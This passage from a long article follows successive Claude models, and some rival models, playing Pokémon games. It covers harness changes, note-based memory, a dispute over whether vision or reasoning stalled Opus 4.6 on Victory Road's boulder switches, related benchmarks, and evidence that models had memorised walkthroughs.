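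A quick first test would be to show a fresh copy of Opus 4.5 the saved screenshots and have it describe the spot with the arrows, once with no goal and once after reading that the elevator is to the right. If it named the arrows only the first time, it would be able to see them well enough, and the goal would be interfering. Distinguishing the friend's account from the simpler one would still require examining the model's internals.

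### What a map would have supplied

The post compares Claude's run with one by OpenAI's GPT-5.1, which had just finished Pokémon Crystal in 9,454 actions and 108 hours, only about three times as long as a person takes. Gemini 2.5 Pro's first run through the shorter Pokémon Blue had taken 813 hours.

GPT-5.1's harness was fairly minimal compared with those of the earlier winning runs, but it included a minimap, and its prompt made exploration the first priority. The map fills in only as the model walks around, so it helps little if the model heads straight for its goal. Exploring nearly all of an area first gives the model a record it can consult at any time. It then no longer has to recognise each feature in a picture when it needs it, or work out from a series of screenshots how rooms connect. The harness also let GPT-5.1 place markers on the map and hand route-planning to a navigator that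 reasoned about the path.

Such a map would have made Claude's worst habits harder to keep up. Viewers complained that it would spend days looking for an entrance 30 tiles to the right without ever walking more than 20 tiles that way, or leave one corner of a room unexplored because it was convinced that the answer was elsewhere. A map would have shown that corner as unvisited regardless of what Claude believed.

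The two runs don't show how much of GPT-5.1's advantage came from the map. The models, games and actions all differed, and GPT-5.1's actions took about 41 seconds on average, nearly twice as long as Claude's. Gemini 3 Pro, a newer Google model, needed about 424 hours for Crystal on its own harness. No one had run all the leading models through a full game on one harness, because it took too long and cost too much, and each of the three main developers had free use of only one company's models. The post concludes that better models and better harnesses were both raising performance, and that better harnesses were perhaps more effective at that point.

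### Living by notes

The friend compared Claude to a person with anterograde amnesia, who can't form new memories and gets through life by constantly writing notes. Claude's training ended before the game began, so it could learn from the game only through its notes. With a good note, it could play like a human for a while, but a single false assumption in its notes could delay it for days. The friend expected future Claudes to have the same limitation unless Anthropic found a better way to give them memory.

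A commenter who used Opus 4.5 for programming found that it relied on piles of text files there too. The model did excellent work, but the commenter was reading the files and making small corrections, whereas no one corrected its notes on the Pokémon stream.

The friend's later post, *A year late, Claude finally beats Pokémon*, describes the rest of the run. When the December post came out, Claude was in Silph Co., a large office building where the player needs a Card Key to open doors. The key lies on the floor in an out-of-the-way corner. Opus 4.5 wrongly treated items on the ground as worthless and usually failed to notice them, although the harness put a small text label on them. When it did see the key, which was rare, it often dismissed it as an irrelevant character. It couldn't keep track of the building's many floors, so it checked the same ones again and again. One day it picked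 up the key for no apparent reason. Silph Co. had taken just over 50,000 actions, compared with 29,000 for everything before it. The mistake about items caused most of the delay, and weak memory let Claude repeat the search without learning much from it.

Viewers had dreaded the Safari Zone and its step limit, but Claude got through it in about 8,000 actions by searching systematically and keeping good notes on where it had been. It got SURF but left behind the Gold Teeth, which the player trades for STRENGTH, the move for pushing boulders. Claude knew about the trade and had mentioned STRENGTH earlier. The friend had complained since March about this habit of planning for one goal at a time. Much later, when Claude needed STRENGTH, it used its notes to get back to the Gold Teeth quickly.

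The Cinnabar Mansion took 112,000 actions, almost half of the whole run, and the friend compared Claude's eventual discovery of the Secret Key there to monkeys finally typing Shakespeare. Each switch in the Mansion opens some barriers and closes others, so a note that a door is shut is useful only if it also records the state of the switches. Patient note-taking had helped in the Safari Zone, where the layout stayed the same, but in the Mansion Claude had to understand how its own actions changed the layout. It couldn't work out which presses affected which barriers, and kept writing its mistakes into the notes.

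Viewers repeatedly declared the run doomed and asked Hershey to step in, and each time Claude eventually stumbled on the answer. One viewer concluded that persistence had made up for a lack of skill, since a person who played this badly would have given up long before. The friend suspected that Claude was patient partly because it couldn't remember enough of its failures to get bored. By about 230,000 actions, Claude had all eight badges and was stuck on the boulder puzzles of Victory Road, the cave before the Elite Four. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 two weeks after Claude entered the cave, and the stream started over with the new model.

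## 2026: Claude finishes the game, and a dispute over what had stopped it

Claude Opus 4.6 reached Victory Road after about 30,000 actions, whereas Opus 4.5 had used about 230,000 by the time it was stuck there. Victory Road is a three-floor cave where the player must solve a series of puzzles by moving boulders with STRENGTH, according to *Victory Road (Kanto)*, a page in the fan-written encyclopedia Bulbapedia. Each puzzle has a floor switch, which the game draws as a small circle on a single tile. Pushing a boulder onto the switch lowers a barrier elsewhere. The player can't pull a boulder back, so it helps a lot to know where the switch is before pushing.

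According to the friend's account in *A year late, Claude finally beats Pokémon*, Opus 4.6 couldn't see the switches. It solved the first puzzle by pushing the boulder onto every tile it could reach. The later puzzles had more tiles to try. Claude began to doubt that there was a switch at all, and it stayed stuck for months.

### Opus 4.7 and a changed harness

For the next run, with Opus 4.7, Hershey gave Claude two new tools. One let it zoom in on a chosen part of the screen. Language models often make out details better in an enlarged picture, even though it contains no new information. The friend suspected that Hershey had the switches in mind, and found it ironic that Opus 4.7 could see them without zooming. The tool did help in the Team Rocket Hideout, where Claude could tell which way the arrows pointed after zooming in.

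The other tool let Claude save screenshots, or pieces of them, to look at later. In Cerulean City, Claude walked past the Pokémon Center because it had a blue roof, which marks a shop in later games. When Claude found the real shop, it was briefly confused, then went back to its saved screenshot and worked out that the first building was probably the Pokémon Center. The friend thought this tool helped a little but didn't determine the run's outcome.

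Commenters pointed out a third change, which was that Claude could now queue more button presses in one action, including repeated presses of A in conversations and menus. One guessed that this mattered more than the zoom tool, because wild Pokémon constantly interrupt players in Victory Road. Claude could now run from them in fewer actions, which left more of its context window for the puzzles.

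Hershey had also taken help away. One of the post's two authors wrote in the comments that the critic model was gone, along with the hints for interpreting the picture, much of the general advice in the prompt, and some limits on notes and button presses meant to prevent mistakes. Nobody had run the older models on the new harness, so the combined effect of all these changes is unknown.

Opus 4.7 finished Pokémon Red in May 2026, after 325 hours. It could reason through the boulder puzzles, though not well. In one, its notes and screenshots both showed that the switch was to the left, but it took nearly a day to realise that it should keep trying to push the boulder left. The friend saw this as a weakness in spatial reasoning, and poor vision seems an unlikely explanation.

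Claude got through the Elite Four faster than some viewers had expected. After losing a close match to the Champion, it remembered to buy healing items and revives before trying again. Earlier Claude models had neglected this kind of preparation. Opus 4.7 had also worked out how other trainers start battles, and could avoid the trainers it saw on the screen.

Claude still made some odd visual mistakes. In Silph Co. it mistook a locked door for a conveyor belt, so it couldn't work out where to use the Card Key. Eventually it gave up, did something else and solved the problem when it came back. The friend thought most people would notice that a conveyor belt made no sense in that spot.

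The friend counted this readiness to give up as progress, but a commenter thought it had also wasted a lot of Claude's time. Changing tactics helped within a puzzle, but Claude also abandoned whole dungeons it could have finished, and then had to walk back to them. When it had trouble in the dark Rock Tunnel, for example, it left to get FLASH, a move that lights up caves. FLASH made no difference, because the harness already marked the walkable tiles in the tunnel.

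Luck may also have helped. DIG lets a player leave a cave immediately, but using it in Victory Road resets the boulders. According to one commenter, earlier Claudes would get confused and desperate, dig their way out and lose hours of progress. Opus 4.7 found the item that teaches DIG when none of its Pokémon could learn it, and later threw the item away to make room in its bag. Another commenter doubted that DIG would have ended the run, because Opus 4.7 kept good notes on its solutions. It had efficiently solved the same puzzles several times, though it didn't need to repeat them.

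The longer button sequences also make it hard to compare the runs by number of actions. One commenter thought Opus 4.7 had probably needed more button presses than Opus 4.6 to make the same progress. An older model with the same freedom might have been faster, or might have made more mistakes per action. The friend said Opus 4.7 was smarter than its predecessors, but not by a big leap, and that the small improvements had finally added up to a win.

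### Had Opus 4.6 seen the switch?

According to the friend, the final improvement in vision let Claude finish the game. A commenter who remembered the runs in detail disagreed. In the commenter's account, Opus 4.6 and perhaps Opus 4.5 could see that the switch was a distinct tile. Claude considered various ideas about what the tile might be but showed strangely little interest in it. Often it assumed the tile was an item and moved on, because it cared little about items. At other times it dismissed the tile as "floor decoration".

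Occasionally Claude did say the tile might be a switch and pushed a boulder towards it on purpose. The commenter also recalled that Claude once wrote down what a switch looked like, and that the note helped it with later puzzles until it deleted the note while tidying its memory. Sometimes it thought to look for the right tile before pushing anything, but then a ladder or something else would distract it, and it would go back to bumping into walls in search of invisible doors.

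The commenter concluded that this was mostly a failure of reasoning and strategy, and partly one of visual memory. A child who had got this far in the game would remember what an item looks like, so would know that the circle wasn't one. But even after Claude established that the tile wasn't an item, it tended to call it decoration. A player who needs somewhere to push a boulder should first try the one walkable tile that looks different from the rest.

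The commenter has the better evidence about Opus 4.6. The friend admits to not following that run closely, and Opus 4.7's success doesn't show that vision was the cause, because the model's reasoning and the harness had also changed. A model that describes the tile and suggests that it's a switch has clearly seen something. But the account depends on one viewer's memory, and the commenter was unsure of some details.

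Vision could also have been part of the problem even if Claude could see the switch. If Claude could make out only that one tile was a bit different, "decoration" was a reasonable guess. If Claude had seen more clearly, the tile might have looked like something to press, and Claude would have needed less reasoning to get the right answer.

Starting many copies of Opus 4.6 from the same saved game in Victory Road could separate the two explanations. Some would play as before. Others would get a note they couldn't delete, describing what a switch looks like but not where it is. A third group would have the switch labelled on the screen. If the description helped almost as much as the label, Claude could see well enough but had lacked the right idea or forgotten it. If only the label helped, vision was the obstacle. If Claude got stuck even with the label, its main trouble was planning how to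 move the boulder, as it seems to have been when one push held up Opus 4.7 for a day.

There is good evidence outside Pokémon that vision remains a weak point for models and that extra reasoning can't easily make up for it. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Extra reasoning helped far less with these questions than with text and symbols.

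That supports the friend, since Opus 4.6 had months to reason about the switches. But the same test also gives some support to the commenter's picture of a model that sees the switch on one visit and dismisses it on the next. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right every time, across repeated attempts and close variants of a question. Kelly and colleagues built the test from questions that at least one of five models, including Opus 4.7, had already gotten wrong, so the 73% isn't the share of visual mistakes in ordinary use. Each question also stood alone, so the test can't measure how much deleting its note set Claude back.

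The dispute affects how to interpret Claude's months in Victory Road. The friend thinks reading pixelated graphics is arguably a separate ability from general reasoning, so Pokémon Red was never an ideal test of reasoning. A footnote adds that vision does seem to be connected with navigation, which is much closer to reasoning. If the commenter is right, the time Opus 4.6 spent in the cave is evidence against its reasoning ability.

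### How much the harness still mattered

Gemini had finished the game in 2025, a year before Claude, but with the elaborate harness that Bradshaw had criticised. Joel Zhang then tried harnesses that gave it progressively less help. About two months before Claude's win, a newer Gemini finished Pokémon Blue with a harness that the friend considers comparable to Claude's. This harness left out the minimap, the specially prompted instances for finding paths and solving boulder puzzles, and the ready-made data on which tiles Gemini could walk on. Gemini could still write its own Python programs to plan routes, and the friend leaves it to readers to decide how reasonable that is.

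In *The PokeAgent Challenge*, Karten, Grigsby and colleagues (2026) varied the model and the harness separately on the opening of Pokémon Emerald, up to the first gym leader. They ran five models on one harness. It had tools for finding paths and looking up facts, and it used separate model instances for battles, puzzles and checking progress.

The choice of model made a large difference. Gemini 3 Flash took about 2 hours 24 minutes on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also reached the goal, but took between 6 hours 25 minutes and 20 hours 45 minutes. An average human player needed 1 hour 22 minutes. The times depend on how quickly a model answers as well as how well it plays, because the game kept running while the model was thinking, whereas on Claude's stream the game waits.

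The harness made at least as large a difference. With no harness, the models completed effectively 0% of the task. They wandered, repeated actions that had failed and got stuck in conversations. Karten and colleagues also tried harnesses built for programming, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, and gave them tools for reading the game state, pressing buttons and finding paths. With these, models that had succeeded on the specialised harness often made false assumptions about their progress. The researchers blamed a lack of robust long-term memory and detailed, regularly updated plans.

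So it makes little sense to ask what percentage of a win belongs to the model. A strong model with no memory makes no progress, and on a good harness one model can take several times as long as another. The paper also found that the public Pokémon projects had no shared definition of a "step", "action" or "turn", a problem the commenters had also raised about Claude's runs.

In the fastest entry in the accompanying competition, a language model divided the route into smaller goals and wrote a script for each. The team then trained neural networks to imitate the scripts and improved the networks through trial and error. The networks, which were much quicker than the language model, reached the first badge in about 40 minutes, less than half the time of the best entry that relied on a language model throughout.

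### Memorised walkthroughs and the FireRed run

The friend's second objection to Pokémon Red as a benchmark was that the internet is full of walkthroughs, and every language model has clearly been trained on them. The friend now attributed Gemini's early lead over Claude to this, since Gemini had memorised that the way out of Cerulean City was past a tree on the east side. Later Claudes had memorised this too, along with the order of the main events and the rough locations of dungeon exits and important moves.

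The friend still thought that the models' own ability contributed most to their results, because the models seemed to know little or nothing about solving individual puzzles. That fits Claude's trouble in Victory Road, where it knew roughly what to do but not where to push the boulders. One reader wondered whether Anthropic had trained Opus 4.7 on the game after all the publicity. Another replied that Anthropic would surely have done so earlier, and that the improvement was too gradual to suggest such training.

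In June 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Fable 5 had finished Pokémon FireRed, a 2004 remake of Red. The model used a minimal harness that gave it only raw screenshots, with no maps, navigation aids or data from game RAM. Anthropic said earlier Claude models had struggled with FireRed even with extra tools.

Bradshaw reported in an update that the run took just over 50 hours. Opus 4.7 took more than six times as long to finish Red with a light harness, and GPT-5.5 took about an hour longer than Fable to finish FireRed with a heavy harness. By his figures, FireRed takes an average person about 30 hours, slightly longer than Red, so game length can't explain why Fable was faster than Opus 4.7.

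He had reservations, however. Anthropic had released only two short, edited videos rather than a full recording, and it soon took one of them down. An analysis of those videos also led him to tentatively suspect that the training data included earlier playthroughs.

A blogger, qingze, then built a similar harness and published the complete logs. *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased* explains that Fable received one screenshot at a time and its own notes, and could only press buttons or rewrite the notes. Every 20 turns, a summary replaced the history. Fable played a Chinese translation of FireRed that didn't pause while the model was thinking, and won the first badge in 1,785 turns for about $65. This makes Anthropic's claim more credible, although the replication covers only the first of eight badges.

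The logs also show that Fable already knew parts of the game. The prompt included an instruction not to rely on its memory of Pokémon games, but 141 turns before it received Oak's Parcel, it wrote in its notes that it would have to collect the parcel from a shop in Viridian City. It recognised an opponent on Route 3 by his famous line about shorts and tried to recall his team. It also used the English names for towns and people, although all the on-screen text was in Chinese.

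qingze then tried Pokémon Crystal, also in Chinese, with the same model and harness. In 763 turns and three attempts from the beginning, Fable never got past Route 29, at the very start of the game. It understood that it could jump down the ledges there but not climb back up, searched systematically for gaps and wrote down its failures. qingze concluded that Fable's fluency in FireRed came from detailed memories of that game, since it seemed to know Crystal only in outline.

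The parcel is strong evidence that Fable remembered the plot, but the comparison with Crystal is weaker evidence. Each game had only one session, and Crystal, made for an older console, has coarser graphics, so vision could account for part of the difference. qingze proposed a better test, using a version of the game with an altered map. A model relying on memory would head the wrong way, but it would recover if it could navigate by sight.

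Newer models have mostly been tested on the familiar map. In October 2026, *SpeedrunBench* (2026) measured how quickly models could reach the first badge of Pokémon Blue. It counted frames, the individual images the game draws, which avoids having to define an action. Claude Opus 5 needed 160,021 frames, or about 45 minutes of game time. GPT-5.6 Sol needed 283,474 and Grok 4.6 needed 477,140, while Kimi K3 stalled soon after the start. The human record is about 40,435, so the best model took about four times as long as an expert who has memorized the route.

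A full run of Pokémon Red in September 2026 divided the work differently again. Downing (2026) reports in *Developer says AI decision model Jev beat Pokémon Red* that Jev, which isn't a language model, finished the game in under a week by choosing its moves from a list of options. When it reached a dead end, Claude Opus 5 coached it through.
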